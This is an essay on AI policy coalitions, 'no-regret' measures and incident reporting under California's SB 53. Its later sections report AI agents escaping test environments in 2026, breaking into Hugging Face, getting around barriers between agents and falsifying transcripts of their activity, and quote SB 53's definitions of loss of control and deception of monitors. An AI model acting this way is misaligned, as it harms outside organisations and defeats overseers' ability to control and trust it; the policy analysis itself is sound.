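# AI policies that ethics, industry, security and catastrophic-risk advocates can all support, and what they leave out

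## The four constituencies and the laws they contest

AI policy consists of the laws, regulations and official practices governments use to try to steer how companies build and use artificial intelligence. Since about 2023, a growing part of it has dealt with general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Anthropic's Claude, which companies train on enormous amounts of data and which can write, program or carry out tasks on a computer. The companies that train the most capable of these models are called frontier developers. Laws differ on which companies qualify, and usually set the threshold by the amount of computation used in training.

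People want rules for AI companies for different reasons. Some worry about the discrimination and fraud that AI systems already make worse. Others worry about foreign spies, or about an accident that could kill a large part of humanity. They often support the same bill anyway, because a legislator who needs votes has little reason to insist that all supporters make the same argument. This section covers four constituencies, meaning groups that will put political effort into a measure for their own reasons.

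### What each group fears and asks for

Ethics and rights advocates include AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation in Berlin and Zurich; Common Sense Media, an American group concerned with children and technology; and TechEquity Action in California. They worry about harms people already suffer: biased decisions about jobs or benefits, surveillance, manipulation, and the concentration of power in a few firms. They want government to ensure transparency, public oversight and some say for the people affected. AlgorithmWatch, for example, develops methods for fundamental-rights impact assessments, structured studies of how a system would affect people's rights.

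Industry includes the frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others) and trade associations such as the Chamber of Progress and TechNet, whose members often have different interests from the developers. Companies fear compliance costs, the exposure of trade secrets, and legal liability for what other people do with their models. They ask for light requirements, preferably ones that match what they already do. They can also gain from regulation, since a firm that has passed an outside check can cite the result to a court or a customer.

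The national-security constituency is less visible in state legislatures because it works mostly through federal agencies and research institutes, such as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Its members fear that a hostile state will steal a model or use one to attack a power grid, or that a terrorist will use one to get expert help with a weapon. They usually ask for tests of models' weapons-related abilities and better security at AI laboratories.

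Catastrophic-risk advocates fear some of the same events on a larger scale. They also fear loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside what its developer authorised and the developer cannot promptly stop it. This group includes the Center for AI Safety, which organised a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction; the Secure AI Project; and Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Their requests range from disclosure to outright limits. In November 2026, *Newsom*, from the campaign site AI Special Session, called on California to immediately cap the use of AI to do AI research. The governor's expert panel had recommended only a standby power to impose such a cap.

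These groupings are rough, and many people belong to two of them. Heads of major AI companies, for example, signed the extinction statement. Industry also split in 2024 over SB 1047, a California safety bill. Several of the largest developers fiercely opposed it and others did not, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

The overlap is clearest in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested after he vetoed that bill. One of its three co-leads was the president of the Carnegie Endowment, and its writing group included Inioluwa Deborah Raji, known for audits of racial and gender bias in facial recognition. Commenters on the draft included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and leading voice on catastrophic risk; Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of forecasts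 of catastrophe; and Janet Napolitano, a former US secretary of homeland security. Commenting on the draft did not mean endorsing it, and the writers took no position on any particular bill. Still, their main recommendations were whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, public disclosure of safety information and a system for reporting adverse events. Most of what California has since enacted for frontier developers derives from these recommendations.

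### The SB 53 coalition

SB 53, by State Senator Scott Wiener, turned those recommendations into law in 2025. The analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) for a hearing on 16 July ends with a list of every organisation that had registered a position on the bill, which is one of the best available pictures of a mixed AI coalition.

Forty names are listed under "support", but three are variants of Encode, a youth-led AI advocacy group, so the number of separate bodies is probably a little lower. About a dozen are recognisably catastrophic-risk organisations, including Redwood Research, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Existential Risk Observatory. Roughly as many come from consumer, privacy, labour and civic politics, including Common Sense Media, Oakland Privacy, the service employees' union SEIU, a district council of iron workers and the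 Children's Advocacy Institute. A few small companies also signed, including Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant. The three sponsors were also a mixture: Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project, and Economic Security California Action, which usually works on household income.

Iron workers may have supported SB 53, a catastrophic-risk bill, partly because of a section that has little to do with catastrophe. That section set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The bill reserved three of the consortium's fourteen seats for labour organisations and three for ethicists, consumer advocates and similar representatives. It also told the planners to try to place the cluster within the University of California, another listed supporter. These provisions don't prove there was a bargain, but they are an ordinary way to give groups their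 own reason to support a bill.

The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. Four more groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed it unless amended. The Chamber of Progress called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and evasion of human control too abstract to regulate. The California Chamber of Commerce objected, among other things, that a law aimed at large developers would miss dangerous models from small ones, and asked that companies be allowed to rely on the "model cards" they already publish. It also said it expected amendments could settle its objections, and warned the legislature of competing views within industry.

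The list includes no frontier developer or national-security body on either side. But the committee's amendments confined the bill to companies with annual revenue above $100 million, a threshold Anthropic had proposed nine days before the hearing. The security institutes had exerted their influence earlier, through the governor's working group. The list therefore shows two constituencies in favour and part of a third against, on one date, before the text was final. Supporters also wrote that the bill's demands were minimal compared with what companies were already doing voluntarily, an argument that should make a catastrophic-risk advocate hesitate.

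### Five measures and seven laws

A consensus measure is one that most of the four constituencies support, whatever they think of a particular draft. Five such measures come up often.

- Incident reporting obliges a developer to tell a public authority, within a fixed time, about dangerous events such as the theft of a model or a loss of control.
- Whistleblower protection forbids a developer to silence or punish workers who report serious danger or a breach of the law.
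- Model evaluations are tests, by the developer or by outsiders, of whether a model can do dangerous things and whether its safeguards hold.
- Published safety reports set out how a developer assesses and limits severe risks, and what it found when it tested each new model.
- Protection of model weights means guarding the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, since whoever copies them has the model.

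The laws that contain these measures, or once would have, are few and recent.

- European Union, AI Act (2024): regulates AI mainly by the riskiness of its use, and adds duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes above 10^25 operations of training computation.
- California, SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024): would have required safety protocols before training, a shutdown capability and outside audits, and would have barred the release of unreasonably dangerous models.
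- California, SB 53 (2025): requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state, and protects whistleblowers; it prescribes no particular safety standard.
- New York, RAISE Act (through both houses in June 2025, and since enacted): a similar law, with 72 hours to report an incident in the June 2025 version where SB 53 allows 15 days.
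- Illinois, SB 315 (on the books by September 2026): the Illinois counterpart, which CalMatters groups with New York's as similar to SB 53.
- California, SB 813 (2026): creates a framework for independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI systems for safety and risk.
- California, AB 1405 (2026): creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) summarises it.

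Neither of the two 2026 laws requires a company to hire an auditor, but that may soon change. Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face in July. Newsom then asked a panel of four experts for stronger proposals. In November, CalMatters listed them in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*: mandatory outside testing, state safety standards, faster incident reports, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. By 23 November, Newsom had draft legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

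### The quarrel over distraction

Ethics advocates and catastrophic-risk advocates took the same side on SB 53, though they had been at odds two years earlier. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, quotes its conclusion that fearmongering about existential risk is not constructive. Similar complaints continue. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, telling a Lisbon conference in November 2025 that AI was already killing people through unemployment, surveillance and disinformation. The paper dismisses existential risk on the ground that strategic misalignment, roughly an AI system's pursuit of aims at odds with its makers', had never materialised, a premise that is much harder to defend after the incidents of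 2026.

Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms is an empirical question, and for some years both sides mostly just asserted their answers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. In one version, talk of extinction creates hype by making AI sound powerful, the hype attracts money, and present harms go unattended. Supporting this version requires showing that hype increased, that talk of extinction caused the increase, and that the hype drew attention away from those harms. The second step looks weak, since the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm.

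*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best direct test, three preregistered survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Each participant read five news items on one topic, either existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits, except for a control group that read none. All then rated various outcomes. In the last study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely it was and how much it would matter. The existential items raised belief in AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms. People in every group thought immediate harms more likely than catastrophe.

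In the second study, readers of the existential items rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest study found no such drop. On balance, the experiments are strong evidence against the idea that individual readers have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying about catastrophe leaves less for other harms.

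Legislatures, however, do have a fixed amount of committee time, and foundations a fixed amount of money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) rightly observes that the experiments leave open what happens in agenda-setting and funding. The little evidence available is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, dealt with bias, fraud and job losses alongside the dangers of the largest models, while the British government's AI summit a few days later gave most of its discussion of risk to catastrophe. On public opinion, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise concern about AI, whereas warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise anyone for long. Catastrophic-risk advocates who want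 mass support therefore probably need to talk about nearby harms.

AlgorithmWatch's position is more careful than the 2023 polemics. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously but object to making artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities, the sole focus of policy. They mainly criticise multiplying even a one per cent chance of extinction by the value of all future generations, because the product will outweigh any harm to people now alive, including violations of their rights. They add that the one per cent is only an expert's guess. They conclude that the two outlooks could in theory inform each other but will stay at odds as long as one uses a method that always overrides the other.

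This is a serious objection to a method of setting priorities but a much weaker one to a shared bill, because people can want companies to report accidents without accepting the multiplication. Mike Kubzansky, chief executive of the philanthropic Omidyar Network, pointed out in 2024 that both camps want guardrails, for different reasons, and that their infighting gets in the way. But they can agree only on measures that both sets of reasons support. A cap on automated AI research has no obvious appeal to a privacy group or a union, and most companies will fight it. A coalition built around the five consensus measures might secure most of the reduction in catastrophic risk that policy could achieve, or it might leave the provisions that only catastrophic risk justifies without enough supporters to pass.

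## What makes a measure "no-regret", and the argument built on it

The phrase "no regrets" comes from climate policy, where it described action worth taking even if global warming proved mild. Much like AI legislators now, climate negotiators had to make decisions together while disagreeing about the size of the danger. Their use of the phrase over the next decade is a useful warning.

### "Worth doing anyway"

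In January 1989, days after George H. W. Bush became president, Secretary of State James Baker spoke to a meeting of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. He said that governments probably should not wait for science to settle every uncertainty, but that the first steps should be justified on their own merits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *40-Nation Environmental Panel*. Energy efficiency was the standard example, since it would reduce both carbon dioxide emissions and dependence on foreign oil. Bert Bolin, who chaired the panel, called efficiency critically important but insufficient by itself, because fossil fuels provided 80 to 85 per cent of the world's energy.

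The phrase soon became official American policy. *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, which Hecht and Tirpak wrote in 1995 as officials of the Environmental Protection Agency, lists it among three principles that the United States brought to the negotiation of the 1992 climate convention. These principles were that governments should adopt policies useful in their own right, count every greenhouse gas, and make only voluntary commitments. European governments wanted binding targets and timetables, which the United States refused.

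*U.S. Global Climate Change Policy* (Parker and Blodgett, 2009) describes the plan that the Bush administration published in December 1992. The plan collected existing and already planned programmes, such as efficient lighting and limits on methane from landfills, that were mainly meant to save energy and reduce air pollution. Officials expected American emissions to rise by between 1.4 and 6 per cent from 1990 to 2000, compared with 13 per cent under business as usual. Emissions rose by 14.3 per cent. The Clinton administration, which had expanded the programmes and missed a stricter goal, blamed unexpected economic growth and a Congress that had not fully funded them, so the figures don't prove that the programmes achieved nothing. But measures chosen for their other benefits may not be enough to solve the main problem. Parker and Blodgett also note that the approach appealed to both administrations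 because neither had to ask Congress for new powers.

The IPCC treated no-regret measures as a starting point. The *Summary for Policymakers* of its second assessment defined them as measures whose benefits to society, such as lower energy costs and cleaner air, at least equal their costs, even without counting the benefit to the climate. It reported agreement that energy efficiency could improve by perhaps 10 to 30 per cent over two or three decades at no net cost, and added that the risk of climate damage gave reasons to go further. The Reason Foundation, an American free-market think tank, was content to stop at no-regret measures and recommended them as an alternative to President Clinton's emissions target. Supporters of a modest AI law may likewise see it as a first step or as all that is needed, and its text rarely shows which.

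Economists asked why nobody had already taken a measure that pays for itself. The IPCC's *No Regrets Options*, part of its third assessment, argues that such measures exist only where markets or institutions work badly and a government can correct the fault for less than the gain. In economic models that assume an efficient economy, there are none. This reasoning applies fairly well to AI. A developer pays the whole cost of guarding its model weights but bears only part of the damage if a hostile state steals them, so it will probably guard them less than everyone else would like. Where companies' incentives already match the public interest, a measure that everybody supports may well be one that companies were going to take anyway.

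### A definition and its neighbours

The parties to the climate dispute differed mainly about one thing, the severity of warming, so a measure that paid off under the mildest forecast would pay off under the rest. AI policy has no single sceptic to satisfy. The four constituencies differ about which harms are likely, who will suffer them and how much each harm matters. Call one such combination of beliefs and values a worldview. A measure M is no-regret, relative to a stated set of worldviews W, if its net value is at least zero under every worldview in the set:

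v_w(M) ≥ 0 for every w in W

Here v_w(M) is the value, to someone who holds worldview w, of having measure M rather than doing nothing. For a company, that value has to include its commercial interest, because this largely determines whether it will lobby for or against the measure.

The definition doesn't require a measure to achieve much. A law that made developers post a safety slogan on their websites would qualify, provided it cost nothing. People often confuse "no-regret" with several other ideas, and an example with invented numbers makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a legislature can pass one law, and nobody knows whether the danger from AI is mild or severe.

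| Option | Value if danger is mild | Value if danger is severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Incident reporting | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Emergency shutdown power | −2 | 10 | 3 |

Of the two laws, only incident reporting is no-regret, but minimax regret, a rule from decision theory, favors the shutdown power. An option's regret is the gap between what it delivers and what the best option would have delivered in the same circumstances, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the legislature passes incident reporting and the danger proves severe, it gets 3 when it could have had 10, a regret of 7. The name "no-regret" is therefore misleading, because people who won't regret passing such a measure may still bitterly regret passing nothing more.

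Robust decision-making is looser than the no-regret test because it permits small losses. Planners try each option against many possible futures and look for an option that does acceptably well in most of them. Planners who would accept a loss of 2 in the mild case but required a gain of at least 5 in the severe case would also choose the shutdown power.

A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, so the test applies to individuals rather than worldviews. Whistleblower protection is not a Pareto improvement, because it hurts a manager who has hidden a dangerous test result, but all four constituencies could still think it worth having. A logroll is a trade in which each side gets something different and may dislike what the other gets. If the iron workers backed SB 53 only for its public computing cluster, that was a logroll, and they would have little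 reason to defend the rest of the law later. Such a bundle might satisfy everyone even though no provision in it is no-regret.

### Agreement without shared reasons

The related idea with the largest literature comes from legal theory. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) argued that law is possible among people who disagree about basic values because judges and legislators reach "incompletely theorized agreements". They settle a particular result and give narrow reasons for it, without agreeing on a deeper theory. For instance, people can agree to protect endangered species even though some think we owe duties to nature, others value ecological stability, and others hope that an obscure species will yield a medicine.

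People can agree on an abstraction and still disagree about particular cases. People who favour racial equality disagree about affirmative action, and people who know murder is wrong disagree about abortion. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) says that agreement on abstractions helps people to write a constitution, while agreement on particular practices helps them to live under it. In AI policy, "AI should be safe" is an abstraction, while a duty to report a stolen model within 72 hours is a particular practice.

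Sunstein's best example is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for criminal punishment. They could not agree on how to rank crimes by the punishment each deserved, and nobody had the evidence to set sentences precisely by how well they deterred crime. So they based the guidelines mainly on average past sentences. Sunstein defends this as a way to reach a decision, but concedes that the commission may have built old ignorance or prejudice into the rules. SB 53's supporters similarly appealed to what companies already did. People who agree on little else can often agree on existing practice, and the resulting rule is about as good as that practice.

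Calling a measure "no-regret" is a judgement that it is worth having, which an agreement of this sort does not establish. People can agree on a bad rule, as Sunstein says, and they can fail to agree on a good one because they distrust each other. He also observes that legislators who agree only that regulation should be "feasible" or "reasonable" leave the important choices to officials who were not part of the agreement. For a coalition on AI, this creates an obvious risk of drift, in which an enacted law moves toward the goals of its largest constituency.

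His defence applies most strongly to judges, who have little time and no electoral mandate. He writes that democratic politics has no taboo on appealing to deep theories, and he names the women's and environmental movements among those that did so to great effect. Catastrophic-risk advocates can therefore join a coalition and keep talking about catastrophe, as long as they accept that their partners will support its measures for other reasons.

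Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in 2021. They worried about the split between researchers who study present harms and those who study the dangers of more advanced systems. They proposed that the two groups set aside a theoretical dispute when it looks unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. They argued that policymakers treat researchers as experts when the field is united and as interest groups when it is divided. They also thought time was short, because the ways people frame a new technology tend to become fixed.

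They supported this with three precedents. In the early 2000s a public quarrel over nanotechnology polarised that field, which in their view lost a chance to influence policy as a result. In 1975 biologists and lawyers met at Asilomar in California and agreed on standards for recombinant DNA. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s stayed united and helped prepare the treaty of 1972. These cases were chosen to illustrate the argument, so they are weak evidence for it. The opponents of missile defence also seem to have shared an understanding of nuclear deterrence, which makes them a doubtful model for people who share only a goal.

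Stix and Maas suggested cooperation on norms for publishing research that others could misuse, on military AI, on disinformation, and on protecting citizens from opaque control of what they see and do. None of these is among the five consensus measures that now dominate bills on frontier models, although the same reasoning supports both lists.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement that leaves out its reasons can be brittle, because nobody knows in advance which new question will break it. The incidents of 2026 raised such a question when people who had jointly favoured transparency had to decide whether to support a cap on automated AI research. Their earlier agreement didn't help them decide. Stix and Maas also call such agreements a stopgap, since two groups that settle too quickly on policy X may cut short a conversation that would have led both to prefer policy Y. They admit they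 assume that AI problems are urgent and the disputes intractable, which others may deny. The worst case, in their view, is an agreement on something like "responsible AI development", which settles no policy and hides the disagreement. The consensus measures mostly avoid this because their terms, such as 72 hours or 15 days, are specific enough to dispute.

### Two cases that strain the definition

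Suppose a bill on incident reporting does no harm in itself but uses up the legislature's only opportunity to act on AI for several years. The bill is better than nothing on every worldview, but it may be no better than what the legislature might otherwise have passed. In the table above, someone who believes the danger is severe gets 3 from incident reporting. If the same opportunity offered a 50% chance of passing the shutdown power, its expected value would be 5, so using it on incident reporting would leave that person worse off by 2.

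The IPCC noticed this problem and mentions a broader definition, under which a no-regrets policy must not, in hindsight, have prevented a still better outcome, for example through lock-in. It adds that researchers had not taken the idea up. That definition would be too strict, because almost nothing would qualify if a measure had to beat every alternative on every worldview. People with different worldviews usually prefer different measures. It seems better to keep comparing measures with doing nothing, and to estimate separately, for each legislature, how much the lost slot matters. Slots don't seem very scarce in California, which has passed AI safety bills in each year from 2024 to 2026. They may be scarcer in the United States Congress.

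A restriction on open-weight models fails the test more directly. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Many people concerned with security or catastrophe consider this dangerous, because users can strip out the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies. But a start-up that builds on these models would count a restriction as a harm, and so would an advocate who fears the concentration of AI in a few firms. A negative value from one worldview is enough to disqualify the measure, however large the benefit looks to the others.

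The choice of worldviews is therefore very important. An advocate could rescue the restriction by leaving supporters of open models out of W, which would be cheating. An opponent could defeat nearly any measure by dividing the constituencies finely enough, since some faction dislikes every rule. Whoever calls a measure no-regret should therefore name the set before testing the measure. It is more honest to redesign a measure than to leave out the people who object to it. Most supporters of open models don't object to requiring a company to guard the weights it has decided to keep secret. That rule still protects against theft, but it does nothing about the dangers of a deliberate release.

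### The coalition argument in four premises

Some catastrophic-risk advocates think they should put most of their effort into measures that other constituencies also want. The argument for this is about how much the coalition can reduce catastrophic risk, and it has four premises.

1. Coverage is high: the consensus measures contain most of the risk reduction that policy could achieve.
2. Dilution is small: the measures keep most of their catastrophe-relevant content while legislators draft and negotiate them.
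3. Drift is small: the officials who carry out the law keep using it against catastrophic risk.
4. Passing the consensus measures does not lower the chance of passing stronger provisions later.

If all four premises hold, advocates lose little by putting the coalition first. Expert surveys that rank policy measures bear on the first premise, and the drafting history of particular bills bears on the second. The third concerns drift, which is easier to model than to measure. The fourth depends on whether a modest law makes a stronger one easier to pass later or locks in a weak rule.

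A formula shows how the premises combine. Let V be the share of the achievable risk reduction that the coalition can expect to secure, and let q be the chance that the remaining, stronger provisions pass:

V = (1 − drift) × [coverage × (1 − dilution) + (1 − coverage) × q]

The first term in the square brackets is what survives of the consensus measures after negotiation, on the assumption that they do pass. The second is the expected contribution of everything else. Drift then reduces both. The following numbers are purely illustrative. With coverage of 0.7, dilution of 0.4, drift of 0.2 and q of 0.1:

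V = 0.8 × [0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1] = 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36

So the coalition secures a little over a third of what policy could achieve, although the consensus measures initially contained 70 per cent of it. Raising q to 0.4 increases V only to 0.43. Reducing dilution by 0.1 adds about 0.056, while raising q by 0.1 adds 0.024. With these numbers, an hour spent defending strong wording in a consensus bill could easily be worth more than an hour spent on a provision that will probably fail.

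The alternative is an all-or-nothing campaign for the whole, undiluted package. If it succeeds with probability p and suffers the same drift, it yields 0.8 × p, which exceeds 0.36 only if p is above 0.45. Few campaigns for strong AI regulation have had odds like that. But the comparison slightly undervalues these campaigns because it counts a failed one as worth nothing. SB 1047 failed, but it led to the governor's expert report, which in turn led to SB 53.

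The fourth premise matters much more when coverage is low. Suppose advocates let the consensus measures fail and campaigned only for the stronger provisions. At coverage of 0.7 and dilution of 0.4, this could never be the better choice, even if passing the consensus measures reduced q, the chance of stronger law, from certainty to zero, because they are worth 0.42 before drift and everything else is worth at most 0.3. At coverage of 0.3 and the same dilution, the consensus measures are worth only 0.18 and the rest 0.7, so passing them would be a net loss if it lowered q by more than about 0.26. People therefore have much more reason to worry about lock-in if they think the consensus measures leave out most of the benefit than if they think the measures contain most of it.

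The argument also has a gap that no choice of numbers can close. V measures the value of an outcome, but an advocacy group has to decide where its next month of work will do the most good. If privacy groups, unions and security agencies would get incident reporting passed without help, catastrophic-risk advocates add little by joining them and might do better to work on provisions that nobody else will work on. Anyone defending the argument would have to show that their involvement changes the text, for instance by keeping loss of control in the list of events that a company must report. That is plausible, but high coverage alone does not establish it.

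### Measures that depend on each other

The main objection to the formula is that it adds the measures' values. This works only if each measure has the same value regardless of what else the legislature passes, but safety measures are often complements, worth more together than apart. For example, an agency can do little with a report that a model has escaped its developer's control unless it has the power to give orders, and a power to order a shutdown is of little use if the agency never hears about the escape.

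"Coverage" is ambiguous when measures complement each other. Suppose the consensus measures alone would achieve 0.3 of the possible risk reduction, the stronger provisions alone would also achieve 0.3, and the two together would achieve all of it. The consensus measures then contribute 0.3 if counted first, but 0.7 if added to stronger provisions already in place. A coalition that wins only the consensus measures gets 0.3. With that figure in the formula, and dilution, drift and q as before, V falls from 0.36 to 0.20 or less. Raising q to 0.4 can now add up to 0.17, compared with 0.07 before, and an all-or-nothing campaign needs only about a 0.25 chance of success to do better than the coalition.

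Some of this helps the coalition, because the consensus measures also support one another. Whistleblower protection and published safety reports are probably worth more together than separately, because a company will find it harder to publish a misleading report if its engineers can safely contradict it. Other measures overlap, so adding their values can count the same benefit twice. For example, an outside audit and a published report may reveal the same fact.

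California was about to test the more important combination, incident reporting with a shutdown power. SB 53 already required incident reports, but in November 2026 the shutdown power was still a proposal. Anyone estimating the value of incident reporting has to decide whether to assume the shutdown power exists too, and an expert who rates measures one at a time on a questionnaire may assume it does without noticing.

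## Incident reporting

Incident reporting requires a company to tell the government when something dangerous happens. It seems the simplest of the five consensus measures and is among the least controversial. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that the literature on AI governance generally favours it, although writers disagree about the design. As of September 2026, no US federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The duty to report therefore depends on state laws, especially on how they define an incident.

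### From an event to a lesson

Suppose an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks on its own, gets out of a test environment and copies files from another company's server. First, the developer's staff or the victim has to notice. The developer's lawyers then decide whether the event meets the legal definition of an incident. If it does, the developer sends a report. Officials triage the reports they receive, sorting them by urgency. Investigators work out what happened and why. Finally, somebody passes the lesson on to other developers whose systems might fail in the same way.

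If each of these six steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a quarter of dangerous events would lead to a shared lesson. The threshold matters more than most of the steps because the company applies it alone, and officials can't correct a wrong decision about an event they never heard about.

### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, pesticides and healthcare, and compared them on seven dimensions. The last column of the table gives California's choices in SB 53, based on the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws.

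| Dimension | Options | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | Some of both |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, governments | Developers must and the public may, to the state Office of Emergency Services |
| Type of incident | Safety, security, rights | Safety, plus security breaches involving model weights |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss, harm | Mostly harm |
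| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers, with civil penalties |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Official review, optional sharing within government, a yearly summary |

The goal of an incident reporting system affects most of its other design choices. Learning from incidents depends on reporters speaking freely, so a system built for learning should be confidential and run by a body that cannot punish them. Accountability requires a regulator that can act on the reports. Wei and Heim found that few systems do both, because a company that expects a fine has a reason to report as little as it can. They suggest that governments with both goals might need separate systems.

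The most admired system for learning from incidents is aviation's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. The airline regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, handed the running of it to NASA, which has no regulatory power over airlines. NASA removes the reporter's identity, and, with some exceptions, the regulator can't use a report in an enforcement case. When the Federal Railroad Administration copied the arrangement, only 23 of 800 railroad companies took part. Wei and Heim think AI developers may be just as hard to persuade, since they compete fiercely, guard their technical details and have almost no labour unions, which help to run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

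A hospital that recorded only injuries would lose most of the evidence it could learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1 per cent of reported safety incidents caused major harm, and 82 per cent caused none. Another estimate puts near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, at up to 300 times the number of harmful ones. Mandatory reporting is still useful, because manufacturers with a legal duty to report file about 90 per cent of the entries in MedWatch, the central database of the Food and Drug Administration.

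Experience in cybersecurity suggests that the definition of a reportable incident matters, because companies report only what the law requires. A 2023 study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim also cite, found that complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1 per cent when states made companies report data breaches to the attorney general, possibly because firms became more careful. But some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches of it even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw a 13.1 per cent drop in complaints about data breaches.

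### Which incidents each constituency wants to hear about

Ethics and rights advocates want incident reports mainly to hold companies responsible for present harms, such as explicit deepfakes. They also want the people affected to be able to file reports. Raji, who helped write California's expert report, and colleagues have proposed a channel through which citizens' complaints could trigger an audit by a regulator. Most of the reporting systems that Wei and Heim studied handle either safety or rights, but not both. The EU AI Act's definition of "serious incident" covers both, while SB 53 leaves out rights.

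People in national security want reports of stolen models and attacks, but they usually want the details kept secret because describing an unfixed weakness helps future attackers. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan recommended building federal capacity to respond to AI incidents, but Wei and Heim interpret this as mostly about such security incidents.

Companies benefit from learning about failures at their rivals that could also happen to them. They would like a clear and fairly narrow definition of an incident, the same in every jurisdiction, and some assurance that a report won't be treated as an admission of fault. OpenAI has called for common global standards.

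Catastrophic-risk advocates want reports of the events that come before a disaster, such as a model deceiving the people who monitor it or escaping without doing damage. Airline regulators can learn from crashes because the industry survives each one, but anyone who expects an AI catastrophe to be very large or irreversible has to learn almost entirely from near misses.

All four groups can sincerely endorse incident reporting while having different incidents in mind, so which groups get what they wanted depends on how the bill defines "incident".

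### What SB 53 makes reportable

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. Harm results because a catastrophic risk has materialised.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

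"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Property can be intangible, so a large enough theft could qualify even if nobody is hurt.

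A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report needs to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but doesn't have to.

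The office must review the incident reports that developers send. It may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law. From January 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with names removed.

In its findings at the start of the act, the legislature describes timely reporting as a way to keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". Yet most of the definition covers risks that have already hurt somebody.

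### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models in an environment that should have had no internet access. Agents running on these models got out and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share models and data. About 1,200 agents were involved, and some 700 of them joined the attack, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group. The agents also got around the barriers separating them, and some falsified the transcripts of their activity. An internal model that OpenAI had not intended to release was mainly responsible, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company released that month, also took part.

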